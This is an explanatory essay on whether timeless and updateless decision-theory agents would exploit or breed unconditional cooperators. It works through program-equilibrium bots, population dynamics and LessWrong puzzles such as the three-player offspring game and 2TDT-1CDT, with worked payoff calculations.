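# Would timeless and updateless agents create or remove other agents in order to exploit them?

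## The agents and the games

Timeless decision theory and updateless decision theory, which date from around 2009 and 2010, are accounts of rational choice for agents whose decisions others can predict or copy. An agent that follows either theory cooperates with copies of itself in a prisoner's dilemma and, on the usual analysis, defects against players who cooperate with everyone. It therefore scores highest where such players are common and its own kind is rare. If its choices also affect which players exist later, the agent seems to have a reason to create more of the players it exploits, to keep existing ones alive, or to reduce the number of its own kind. Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of these theories, raised the question in September 2011 while discussing a three-player game whose payoffs are offspring.

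Here, an agent exploits another player when it gains by defecting while that player cooperates. A farming agent also gives up some payoff now so that there are more exploitable players later, so an agent can exploit every cooperator it meets without farming any.

### The prisoner's dilemma, with and without source code

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* lists the conventional names for the four possible payoffs. If one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets the temptation payoff, T, and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff, S. If both cooperate, each gets the reward, R, and if both defect, each gets the punishment, P. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S, as when T, R, P and S are 3, 2, 1 and 0.

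| Your payoff | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | R = 2 | S = 0 |
| You defect | T = 3 | P = 1 |

With these numbers, defecting earns exactly one point more than cooperating whatever the other player does (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0). Two players who both defect for this reason get 1 each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Exploiting a cooperator also lowers the pair's total from 4 points to 3, because the exploiter gains one point over mutual cooperation and the victim loses two. That loss hardly matters to a player who cares only about its own score in a single game, but it matters a good deal once points turn into offspring.

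If the players are instead computer programs that receive each other's source code before moving, the choice that counts is the choice of program, and a program can make its move depend on what sort of program it faces. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) explains program equilibrium, the solution concept that the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced for this setting. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that replacing either one would lower the payoff of whoever replaced it. The two programs can both cooperate, even in a game they play only once.

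*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) defines three very simple programs that recur in this literature. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects, whatever code they receive. CliqueBot compares the other program's code with its own and cooperates only if the two are identical. In a game with more than two players, it cooperates only if all the other players are of its own type. Two CliqueBots earn 2 each. If one player replaces its CliqueBot with a program that defects, the codes no longer match, so the remaining CliqueBot also defects and the player who switched earns 1.

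Barasz and colleagues describe a program as unexploitable if no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates. CliqueBot and the unconditional defector are both unexploitable. The unconditional cooperator is exploitable, since any opponent that recognises it can defect against it, taking 3 and leaving it with 0.

CliqueBot is safe but brittle. Adding a comment to one CliqueBot's code makes it and an unmodified CliqueBot defect against each other, even though the two otherwise behave alike. Barasz and colleagues liken an ecology of such programs to all-out war between incompatible cliques. Their remedy starts from FairBot, a program that searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. Running the opponent's code would not achieve this, because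 two programs that each simulate the other never finish.

### What each theory holds fixed

To compare its options, an agent has to imagine taking each one and work out what else would then be different. Decision theories differ on what that includes.

When an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) compares its options, it varies only its own act and what that act physically causes. It holds everything else fixed, including what other players have already decided and what anyone has already predicted.

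In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) proposed that an agent should regard its decision as the output of an abstract computation. When an agent that follows timeless decision theory (TDT) compares its options, it supposes that this output changes everywhere the computation runs and everywhere somebody has predicted it. The agent updates on its observations first, so it treats what it has already learned about its situation as fixed.

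Updateless decision theory (UDT) drops that preliminary step. Wei Dai first stated the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which treats the agent as a program that receives an input (all its memories and sensory data) and returns an output. The agent considers every possible world in which its program might receive that input, or in which something else depends on what the program would return, and picks the output with the highest expected utility over all of them. Even when an observation rules out a world, the agent does not set that world's probability to zero. In a follow-up post of February 2010, the agent instead chooses a whole policy, which is a rule that assigns an output to every input. A UDT agent keeps its prior fixed, meaning the probabilities it assigned before it observed anything.

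In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) name Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and Dai's updateless decision theory among the forerunners of functional decision theory (FDT), and they use a pair of calculators to explain the idea that all three theories share. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. No signal passes between them, yet it makes little sense to imagine one correctly showing a different answer while the other still shows 7336. The same is true of an agent and its copy, and of an agent and a good predictor's model of it.

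The proposal requires imagining that a fixed computation has a different output. This is logically impossible, and no one has a general method for deciding what else would change if it did. Yudkowsky and Soares specify by hand, in a diagram of the problem, what depends on the computation's output. They say that finding these dependencies from observation is perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. The lack of a general method matters little when the other player is an exact copy of the agent, but considerably more when the other player is only similar.

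The first case is a game against an exact copy, with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. A CDT agent assigns some probability q to its copy cooperating and treats q as fixed. Cooperating is then worth 2q, and defecting is worth 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q. Defecting is worth one point more for every value of q, so the agent defects. Its copy reasons the same way and also defects, so each gets 1.

A TDT agent sees two possible outcomes where the CDT agent saw four. If its computation returns "cooperate", both players cooperate and each gets 2. If it returns "defect", both defect and each gets 1, so the agent cooperates. A UDT agent also cooperates, since neither player has observed anything that would make UDT's choice differ from TDT's.

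Defenders of CDT still object that the agent's act has no influence on what its copy does in another room, and that an agent that cooperates gives up a point it could have had. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both positions still have committed adherents. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection by comparing the agents' payoffs. That is a contested way to settle what is rational, but payoffs are what matter in a game where they consist of offspring. A cooperating pair leaves four descendants and a defecting pair leaves two, regardless of which pair reasoned correctly.

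Suppose a timeless agent cannot tell whether it faces a copy. It faces one with probability s, and otherwise a player whose move is unrelated to its own computation. Cooperating gains it one point against the copy (2 instead of 1) and loses it one point against the unrelated player, whether that player cooperates or defects. Cooperation therefore raises the agent's expected score only if s is greater than one half, so a timeless agent's cooperation depends on who it is likely to be facing and does not reflect general goodwill towards other players.

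It is also unclear what counts as a copy. In the discussion under *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a LessWrong post about cases in which TDT appears to earn less than CDT, the poster worried that variants of TDT able to prove that their decisions were not linked would stop cooperating with one another and become CliqueBots. One commenter replied with two programs, Alice and Bob, identical except for a comment that gives the program's name. In a prisoner's dilemma, each sees an opponent that differs from itself only in that comment, so their situations are symmetric, and an adequate version of TDT ought to notice this and cooperate. The reply seems right for Alice and Bob, but it leaves open how much two programs may differ before their decisions are no longer linked, and hence which agents count as a timeless agent's "own kind".

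### Policies that pay off before the facts are known

Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows how an agent's survival can depend on what it would do if it survived. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a ride to the city if the agent will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the promise but can detect a lie with 99% accuracy, and dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

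Once in the city, a CDT agent gains nothing by paying, so it keeps the money. It can foresee this in the desert, so it cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver almost certainly leaves it there. Suppose the driver misjudges one promise in a hundred, honest or dishonest. Assessed from the desert, a policy of paying costs an average of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,990. A policy of refusing costs an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. A UDT agent compares the policies this way and pays. An FDT agent also pays. TDT's choice is less clear, because an agent that has updated on being in the city may regard its rescue as settled.

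The hitchhiker neither creates nor kills anyone, but its policy for what to do in the city determines whether it ever gets there. Similarly, in a population game, how a type of player would act can affect how many players of that type exist.

In the second case, counterfactual mugging, the agent pays for a benefit it knows it will not get. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has come up tails. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Vladimir Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. The agent could not commit itself beforehand, because it learned of the arrangement only after the toss, and it will never meet Omega again.

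Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100, or $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the coin lands tails, paying costs $100 and gains nothing. A UDT agent still pays, because paying is the better policy under its prior, which the result of the toss does not change. A TDT agent has updated on tails, which rules out the branch with the $10,000, and nothing it can still influence will repay the $100, so it would presumably refuse. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, however, calls TDT's answer apparently undefined. It adds that Yudkowsky has argued for paying if the offer recurs, since paying now would then improve the agent's chances in the next round.

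The same disagreement arises in populations. An agent that knows which player it is and which generation it is in may refuse a sacrifice that it would have endorsed before knowing either.

### One-shot, repeated and population games

In a one-shot game the players meet once and nothing follows from the result. The game against the copy was of this kind.

In a repeated game, the same players meet again and remember what the other did. Each can punish defection with later defection and reward cooperation with later cooperation, so even a CDT agent may have good causal reasons to cooperate. These reasons can fail if both players know the number of rounds. In the last round, cooperating can't affect later play, so both defect. Both therefore expect defection in the last round whatever they do, so they also defect in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Repetition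 also gives a player no reason to avoid defecting against an unconditional cooperator, who never retaliates.

In a population game, many players of several types play one another, and types that score well become more common, so the results change which types a player is likely to meet later. The usual rule, called replicator dynamics, multiplies each type's share of the population by its average score and divides by the average score of the whole population. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, puts FDT agents in this general kind of environment, where they compete directly with agents that follow other decision theories.

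In a small example of the rule, the population starts as half unconditional cooperators and half unconditional defectors, who meet at random in pairs. A cooperator scores 2 in half its games and 0 in the rest, for an average of 1, while a defector averages 2. The average over everyone is 1.5, so the cooperators' share falls from 1/2 to 1/3 in the next generation, then to 1/6 and 1/21. The defectors outscore the cooperators in every generation, but as they spread, they have fewer cooperators to exploit. Their own average payoff falls from 2 to 5/3 to 4/3, approaching the 1 point that defectors earn from each other.

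The rule keeps the size of the population constant, so any increase in the cooperators' share reduces the share of some other type, possibly the exploiter's own. A change in shares need not involve births or deaths. Some theorists prefer to read it as players switching strategies, in which case an agent that "breeds" cooperators is converting players who already exist.

No agent in this example looks ahead. A defector that did could see its payoff falling and might wish that defectors in general would hold back. But in a large population, its own restraint would barely change the shares, and other defectors would get most of the benefit. Timeless agents are in a different position because a single decision determines what every copy does. If the copies make up a third of the population, their joint restraint can change the next generation a great deal.

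## Why these agents defect against unconditional cooperators

The suspicion that a timeless agent would breed unconditional cooperators depends on the claim that it would exploit them. The argument for that claim is short:

1. An unconditional cooperator cooperates whatever the agent does, and whatever anyone predicts the agent will do.
2. Against a player who cooperates, defecting earns 3 points and cooperating earns 2.
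3. The agent cares only about its own points, and its treatment of this player affects them in no other way.
4. Therefore the agent defects.

CDT, TDT and UDT agents all defect against unconditional cooperators, but for different reasons. A CDT agent treats every other player's move as fixed, including the cooperator's. A TDT agent treats the cooperator's move as fixed because an unconditional cooperator contains neither a copy of the agent nor a prediction of it. A UDT agent compares policies. If two policies differ only in how they play against unconditional cooperators, they get the same results against everyone else, and the one that defects earns one more point each time the agent meets an unconditional cooperator.

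The third premise is the weakest, especially for a UDT agent, because its treatment of cooperators can also matter in worlds it has ruled out. Somebody might create cooperators only for agents they predict will not exploit them. The argument also assumes a two-player game. In a three-player game with one cooperator, two timeless agents may do better by cooperating.

Nate Soares, who wrote the functional decision theory paper with Yudkowsky, has argued that such agents are not generous by nature. His example alters Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either one box or both that box and a second containing $1,000. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in the first box only if it predicts that the agent will leave the second. If the predictor is right with probability p, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both is worth (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking one box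 is better when p exceeds 0.5005, so a timeless agent leaves the $1,000 behind even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance.

In Soares's version of Newcomb's problem, someone fills both boxes whatever the agent is going to do, and invites it to take either or both. The agent takes both and leaves with $1,001,000. In the original problem, it leaves the $1,000 behind only because the contents of the other box depend on its choice. A copy's move in a prisoner's dilemma also depends on the agent's choice, but the "move" of a rock with "cooperate" written on it does not. Soares concludes that the agent defects against the rock, at least if nothing exists outside that game.

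### Exploitation as a test of good play

Barasz and colleagues require a good program to cooperate with itself and with FairBot, to be unexploitable by any opponent, and to defect against CooperateBot. FairBot does not meet the last requirement, and they describe its cooperation with CooperateBot as wasted utility.

Barasz and colleagues quote the game theorist Ken Binmore, who wrote in the 1980s that rational behaviour "should include the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents". Binmore compared a player without this capacity to a bridge expert who usually loses but explains that he played correctly and would have won if the others had too. But Binmore also thought cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was irrational, so he supports only part of Barasz and colleagues' standard.

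FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, which cooperates unconditionally. Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to argue that this isn't a virtue. Someone with a cold would rather stay at home than infect other people. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, where it would have a small chance of starting a full outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus is in the position of CooperateBot. Cooperating with it would mean going out and infecting one's friends, which hardly anyone would feel obliged to do.

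Patrick LaVictoire, who announced the paper on LessWrong in 2013, argued more generally that the world is not divided into agents and non-agents, and that any natural phenomenon that doesn't predict an agent's actions can count as a CooperateBot or a DefectBot. A program that cooperates with every CooperateBot would therefore make concessions even to rocks because they had not fallen on it.

The example of the cold is persuasive partly because the virus can't respond to its host's plans and nobody minds what happens to it. Barasz and colleagues concede in a footnote that one might well negotiate with a virus that could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, and that the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma if one cared about viruses as much as about healthy friends.

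### Deciding by proof search

FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. It searches for the proof in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express claims about what a program will output. If the axioms prove only truths, no such proof exists for DefectBot, so FairBot defects against it. The proof for CooperateBot is easy because that program returns "cooperate" on every input, so FairBot cooperates and earns 2, although it could have earned 3 by defecting.

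FairBot cooperates with its own copy, even though each program's move depends on a proof about the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If P has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates, which makes P true. Peano Arithmetic can prove this conditional from FairBot's code. According to Löb's theorem, whenever Peano Arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. So both programs find a proof of P and cooperate.

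This reasoning doesn't depend on cooperation being the better outcome. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies program equilibrium at Carnegie Mellon University, made this point to Daniel Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). Two programs that search for a proof of defection, and defect if they find one, would defect against each other by the same theorem.

A working program also has to stop searching for proofs eventually. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) show that no opponent can exploit a version of FairBot that tries only proofs up to a chosen length. But with a limit of ten characters, this program could not find even the proof that CooperateBot cooperates, so it would defect and get 3 points by accident.

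PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot by design. It cooperates with an opponent only if it finds both of these proofs:

- a proof in Peano Arithmetic that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot;
- a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, using Peano Arithmetic plus the assumption that Peano Arithmetic is consistent.

CooperateBot cooperates with PrudentBot, but it also cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore can't prove that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects and earns 3. FairBot does defect against DefectBot, and PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate with each other by the same kind of circular argument as before. PrudentBot cooperates with its own copy for the same reason.

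The extra assumption that Peano Arithmetic is consistent lets PrudentBot predict that FairBot will defect against DefectBot. FairBot defects only because it cannot find a proof that DefectBot will cooperate, so PrudentBot has to prove that no such proof exists. Peano Arithmetic alone cannot establish this, because it cannot prove its own consistency, and inconsistent axioms would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates.

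With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the program named in each row earns the following against the program at the head of each column:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Within this small group, no program does better than PrudentBot against any opponent.

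Barasz and colleagues prove that a program of this kind needs to consider some third party, such as DefectBot. Suppose that a program's move depends only on what it can prove about how the opponent treats it. If it provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates in return. CooperateBot provably cooperates too. The program therefore has the same information about both opponents, so it cannot cooperate with FairBot while exploiting CooperateBot.

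Oesterheld still finds PrudentBot's test "hacky". An exploiter needs to know whether its opponent would still cooperate if the exploiter defected. PrudentBot checks whether the opponent defects against DefectBot, which is only indirect evidence of that. For example, a program that defects against DefectBot's exact code and cooperates with everyone else passes the test, so PrudentBot cooperates with it and earns 2 when it could safely have defected and earned 3.

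Filan suggested a more direct test, in which a program first tries to prove that its opponent would cooperate even if the program defected, and defects if it finds a proof. This program would exploit CooperateBot. Oesterheld thought at first that it might also cooperate with its own copy, but then noticed that to predict the copy, it must show that the copy will not find a proof that defecting is safe. Incompleteness makes it hard to show that something has no proof, so the general principle of exploiting anyone who would cooperate regardless is hard to program.

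### Opponents that respond to how the agent treats cooperators

PrudentBot judges its opponents by how they treat a third party, and other players can judge PrudentBot in the same way. JusticeBot, for example, cooperates with an opponent exactly when that opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot. If the agent may also meet JusticeBots, the third premise fails, because JusticeBots will defect against an agent that exploits CooperateBot, and it will lose points in those games.

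Suppose the agent expects to play c games against CooperateBots and j games against JusticeBots, and can tell them apart. Defecting against the CooperateBots gains it one point in each of those games. It also makes every JusticeBot defect, which lowers the agent's score by two points in each game against them, whether the agent cooperates (2 becomes 0) or defects (3 becomes 1). The agent gains overall only if c is greater than 2j. If c is 80 and j is 20, it gains 80 points and loses 40. If c is 60 and j is 40, it gains 60 and loses 80.

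This comparison applies to an agent that will play all of these games, or that chooses a policy before learning which game it will get. TDT and UDT agents can act differently if they have only one game to play and already know that their opponent is a real CooperateBot. The TDT agent has then ruled out meeting a JusticeBot, so it would presumably defect. The UDT agent still considers the games it might have had, so it may cooperate for the same reason that it pays in counterfactual mugging. However, even a TDT agent that sees CooperateBot's code may not be sure that its opponent is real, because it might be inside a simulation that a JusticeBot is running to see how the agent treats CooperateBot.

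Soares's own exception is a world in which 10% of opponents are rocks marked "cooperate", and the other 90% cooperate only with players who cooperate with them and would also cooperate with the rock. An agent that cooperates with everyone earns 2 in every game. An agent that exploits the rocks gets 3 from them but only 1 from everyone else, for an average of 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. Exploiting the rocks would earn more only if they made up more than half of the opponents. Soares doubts that real populations contain nearly enough of the stricter players for this exception to apply.

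A commenter under LaVictoire's announcement extended JusticeBot into an endless series of programs called pseudo tit-for-tat. Level 0 is CooperateBot. At each higher level, the program simulates its opponent playing against the program one level down and copies the opponent's move. Level 1 is therefore JusticeBot, and level 2 cooperates with any program that would cooperate with JusticeBot.

PrudentBot exploits level 0, so level 1 defects against it. PrudentBot can foresee this and defects against level 1, which makes level 2 defect as well, and so on through the whole series. Two other policies compare with PrudentBot's as follows:

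| The agent's policy | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect at every level (PrudentBot) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Defect at level 0 only | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Cooperate at every level | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

If the five levels are equally common, PrudentBot does worst. Defecting against players at any level is worthwhile only if they are more than twice as common as players at the next level.

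Somebody can write an opponent that punishes any given behaviour, so doing badly against one opponent doesn't show that PrudentBot is badly designed. Barasz and colleagues give the example of TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. PrudentBot does badly against TrollBot because it doesn't let DefectBot exploit it. No program can be best against every possible opponent, so it matters which opponents are common. Barasz and colleagues expect agents to meet players that ignore predictions and players that respond to predictions of how others will treat them, but not TrollBots. The same reasoning suggests that JusticeBots are less common than CooperateBots, because a JusticeBot has to be able to predict how the agent treats somebody else, while even a rock can serve as a CooperateBot without anyone having designed it.

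Oesterheld is less confident that this settles the question. His own alternative to FairBot cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. Two such programs simulate each other, but each step has a chance ε of ending the chain, so they finish after about 1/ε steps and cooperate. Like FairBot, this program cooperates with CooperateBot. When Filan called that "pretty sad", Oesterheld replied that it was not obvious how sad it was, and that it would be difficult to fix.

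Oesterheld agreed that there is no point in cooperating with a rock, but said he would suspect a scheme if a specialist in program equilibrium submitted what looked like a CooperateBot. The specialist might have chosen it at random from a series like pseudo tit-for-tat, in which an agent that exploits the bottom level does worse at the levels above. Filan objected that most things in the world are not agents, and that people do submit foolish programs to real tournaments. Oesterheld accepted this for tournaments. He guessed that perhaps 30% of the programs in them don't work, and thought that an entrant should mostly try to exploit those.

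Their disagreement is therefore largely about what is likely to lie behind an apparent cooperator. That doubt does not arise in a population of only timeless agents and unconditional cooperators. Such a population contains no JusticeBots, so the argument for exploitation holds in two-player games.

### Repeated games and concern for the other player

An unconditional cooperator never retaliates, so repeating the game only increases the gain from exploiting it. Over ten rounds against it, an agent that always defects earns 30 points and an agent that always cooperates earns 20. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move, also earns 20, because the cooperator never defects.

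Repetition also lets an agent identify cooperators without reading their code. Oesterheld suggested playing tit-for-tat for a while and then defecting once, perhaps in round 20, to see what happens. Suppose the agent defects once, cooperates in the next round while it watches for retaliation, and then defects for the rest of the game if there was none. Against another tit-for-tat player, the agent earns 3 and then 0 instead of the 2 and 2 it would have earned by cooperating, so it loses one point. If the opponent is an unconditional cooperator and m rounds remain, including the test, the agent gains m − 1 points. The test is worth making if the probability that the opponent is an unconditional cooperator exceeds 1/m. With ten rounds left, a probability of just over 10% is enough. The agent would lose much more by testing an opponent that never forgives a defection.

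The argument fails if the agent cares enough about the cooperator. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that the usual story about two prisoners is misleading because readers care about a partner who spends three years in jail. The payoffs should include everything a player values. He offers a case in which people would prefer to exploit the other side. Humanity and a machine that values only paperclips compete for a substance that can cure a fatal disease or make paperclips. Mutual cooperation saves two billion lives and yields two paperclips, while exploiting the machine saves three billion lives and yields no paperclips.

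An agent may care about the other player to some degree, valuing each of the other player's points at w times one of its own. Exploiting a cooperator is still worth 3 to the agent, since the victim gets nothing, but mutual cooperation is now worth 2 + 2w. The agent therefore prefers to cooperate with a cooperator if w is greater than one half. Below that level, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma even with the agent's concern for the other player included, so the agent defects. If the points are offspring, the agent spares the cooperator only if it values each of the cooperator's offspring at more than half of one of its own.

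## A three-player game whose payoffs are offspring

In August 2011, a LessWrong contributor writing as orthonormal posed a puzzle about agents that reproduce by playing a three-player prisoner's dilemma. Timeless agents end up sharing the population equally with unconditional defectors, and CliqueBots drive them out altogether. This is puzzling because one would expect timeless agents to flourish, since they cooperate with one another and waste nothing on players they cannot influence.

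### The rules

Omega, who runs the game, picks three agents at random, wipes their memories and shows each of them the source code of the other two. Each agent then privately chooses one of two moves:

- Defecting gives the agent itself 2 children.
- Cooperating gives each of the other two players 3 children, and the agent itself none.

The three players' children join the population, but the players themselves do not return to it. A child is a near-copy of its parent and follows the same decision theory. Each agent wants as many children of its own as possible and does not care about grandchildren, other relatives or other agents of its type. Orthonormal excluded concern for kin so that any cooperation would have to come from the decision theory alone.

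An agent therefore has 3 children for each other player who cooperates, plus 2 if it defects, whatever the others do. But three cooperators have 6 children each, while three defectors have only 2 each. Unlike a player in the two-player game, an agent cannot choose whom to help. If the other players are a copy of itself and a defector, it must help both or neither.

### Timeless agents against unconditional defectors

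A timeless agent that meets two defectors has no children if it cooperates and 2 if it defects, so it defects. If one of the other players is also timeless, the two make the same choice. They have 3 children each if they cooperate and 2 each if they defect, so they cooperate, even though the defector benefits from the cooperation of both. Three timeless agents have 6 children each if they cooperate and 2 each if they defect, so they also cooperate.

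| Players | Children of each timeless agent | Children of each defector |
|---|---|---|
| Three timeless agents | 6 | – |
| Two timeless agents, one defector | 3 | 8 |
| One timeless agent, two defectors | 2 | 2 |
| Three defectors | – | 2 |

A defector between two timeless agents is in the best position in the game. It has 8 children, two more than a timeless agent can ever have.

Let p be the timeless agents' share of a large population. A timeless agent meets two others of its kind with probability p², one with probability 2p(1 − p), and none with probability (1 − p)². Its average payoff is 6p² + 3 × 2p(1 − p) + 2(1 − p)², which simplifies to 6p + 2(1 − p)². A defector has 8 children if it meets two timeless agents and 2 otherwise, so its average payoff is 2 + 6p².

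| Timeless share | Children per timeless agent | Children per defector |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.22 | 2.06 |
| 25% | 2.63 | 2.38 |
| 50% | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 75% | 4.63 | 5.38 |
| 90% | 5.42 | 6.86 |

The timeless agents' lead is 2p(1 − 2p), which is positive when p is below one half and negative when it is above. The minority type therefore reproduces faster, and the shares move towards equality. *Decision Theory Paradox Answer Key* reaches the same balance with a differential equation, which Orthonormal offers as the correct heuristic calculation, not as a rigorous proof.

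He also claimed that timeless agents living alongside defectors reproduce at less than 30% of the rate they would achieve alone. That is wrong per agent, since at equal shares a timeless agent has 3.5 children, or 58% of the 6 it would have in a purely timeless population. The lower figure comes from counting children per draw. An average draw at equal shares produces 5.25 timeless children, which is 29% of the 18 that three timeless agents produce. But on average only half of the players in those draws are timeless, so part of the drop comes from their smaller number rather than lower fertility.

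The balance can be much worse for the timeless agents. Suppose that defecting gives oneself 200 children and cooperating gives each of the others 201. Two timeless agents with a defector still cooperate, because 201 is more than 200. Each gains one child, and together they give the defector 402 more. On average, a timeless agent now has 402p + 200(1 − p)² children and a defector has 200 + 402p². These are equal at p = 1/101, so defectors outnumber timeless agents by 100 to 1. In general, if defecting gives oneself *a* children and cooperating gives each of the others *b*, with *b* greater than *a*, the shares balance at p = 2(*b* − *a*)/(2*b* − *a*).

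The timeless agents would take over the population if the benefit from cooperation were slightly smaller. If cooperating gave each of the other players 199 children instead of 201, two timeless agents grouped with a defector would both defect. Three timeless agents would still cooperate and have 398 children each, while defectors would never get more than 200. At 201, two timeless agents ruin themselves by cooperating even when grouped with a defector, because each gains one child by doing so. Each is right to cooperate if its own children are all that matter.

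### Why CliqueBots win

A CliqueBot cooperates only with its own type, whatever timeless agents do, so they treat it like a defector. Let x, y and z be the shares of defectors, timeless agents and CliqueBots. The payoffs per head are then:

- defectors: 2 + 6y²
- timeless agents: 6y + 2(1 − y)²
- CliqueBots: 2 + 6y² + 4z²

A CliqueBot has 8 children when it meets two timeless agents, as a defector does, and 6 when it meets two other CliqueBots. CliqueBots give nothing to other kinds of agent. If the population is half timeless agents and half CliqueBots, a timeless agent has 3.5 children on average and a CliqueBot has 4.5.

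When defectors are present, timeless agents can have the most children for a while. In a population of 65% defectors, 25% timeless agents and 10% CliqueBots, the timeless agents have 2.63 children each, the CliqueBots 2.42 and the defectors 2.38. The CliqueBots are too rare to meet two of their own kind very often, whereas a timeless agent gains from meeting just one. Orthonormal calls the range of population shares in which timeless agents do best tiny, but it includes populations in which nearly a quarter are CliqueBots.

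The timeless agents' lead doesn't last. CliqueBots outscore defectors by 4z² whatever the mix of types, so the ratio of defectors to CliqueBots keeps falling. Once few defectors are left, CliqueBots outscore timeless agents too, whatever the shares of those two types. In a large population that starts with all three types, CliqueBots eventually make up nearly the whole population.

No program does best against every opponent, so losing to CliqueBots doesn't by itself show that a decision theory is bad. For example, one commenter imagined two brands of CliqueBot, each cooperating only with its own brand. If either brand makes up almost the whole population, it keeps out every newcomer, including the other brand. Losing half of the population to a program that always defects is harder to excuse.

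### Free-riders that nobody can identify

Two years earlier, Wei Dai had posed a related problem known as 2TDT-1CDT. Two of the three players are programs that run TDT, and you design the third. The two TDT programs read your program's code before play begins. Omega then picks two of the three players at random for a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, without telling either who its opponent is. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0.

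Suppose you submit a program that follows CDT. Each of the two TDT programs then has an even chance of facing the other or yours. Its expected payoff is ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, because the other TDT program would defect too and the CDT program defects anyway. The TDT programs therefore cooperate, and yours defects and earns 6 if Omega picks it. If you had submitted a third TDT program instead, all three would have cooperated and yours would have earned 5.

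In both problems, timeless agents cooperate for each other's sake and cannot stop a free-rider from benefiting. In Wei Dai's problem, this is because they don't know which opponent they face. If they knew it was the CDT program, they would stop cooperating. In the offspring game, they know what the defector will do because they have read its code, but they cannot withhold the 3 children from it without also withholding them from each other.

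Yudkowsky (2016), in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*, discusses a larger version with 99 agents that follow a logical decision theory (a family that includes TDT and UDT) and one CDT agent. Each agent plays every other agent once without knowing who its opponent is. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a logical agent earns 98 × 2 = 196 points and the CDT agent earns 99 × 3 = 297. If the logical agents defected, they would all defect together and earn 99 each, so they still do better by cooperating.

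Yudkowsky gives two reasons why this doesn't count in favour of CDT. A logical agent whose algorithm differed just enough that the other 98 didn't mirror its choice could defect and do as well as the CDT agent, so the advantage doesn't come from causal reasoning. He also argues that the tournament is unfair, because the logical agent faces 98 players who mirror its choice and the CDT agent faces none.

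Yudkowsky compares this to finding a $20 bill in the street. Two days ago, Omega bombed an orphanage if the logical agent's algorithm would output picking up the bill. The logical agent leaves the bill there. A CDT agent pockets it and thinks the logical agent foolish, because Omega left long ago. Both agents see the same bill, but the bombing depended only on the logical agent's algorithm. Yudkowsky still concedes that the tournament looks like a natural situation, and that such cases technically refute the claim that logical agents come out ahead on a strictly wider class of fair problems.

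The first reason is stronger, since an unconditional defector would do just as well as the CDT agent. But it does little to help the majority in a population game. If points turn into offspring and players still can't identify each other, defectors outscore timeless agents by one point per game as long as the timeless agents cooperate. Defectors spread until timeless agents make up only half of the population. Below that share, timeless agents stop cooperating, and everyone earns 1.

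Wei Dai still lists the problem among the open questions in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. He is troubled that a CDT agent in a mostly updateless population would not want to become updateless, which removes a major argument for updateless decision theory. The updateless agents would not profit from switching to CDT either, because the same reasoning would lead all of them to switch.

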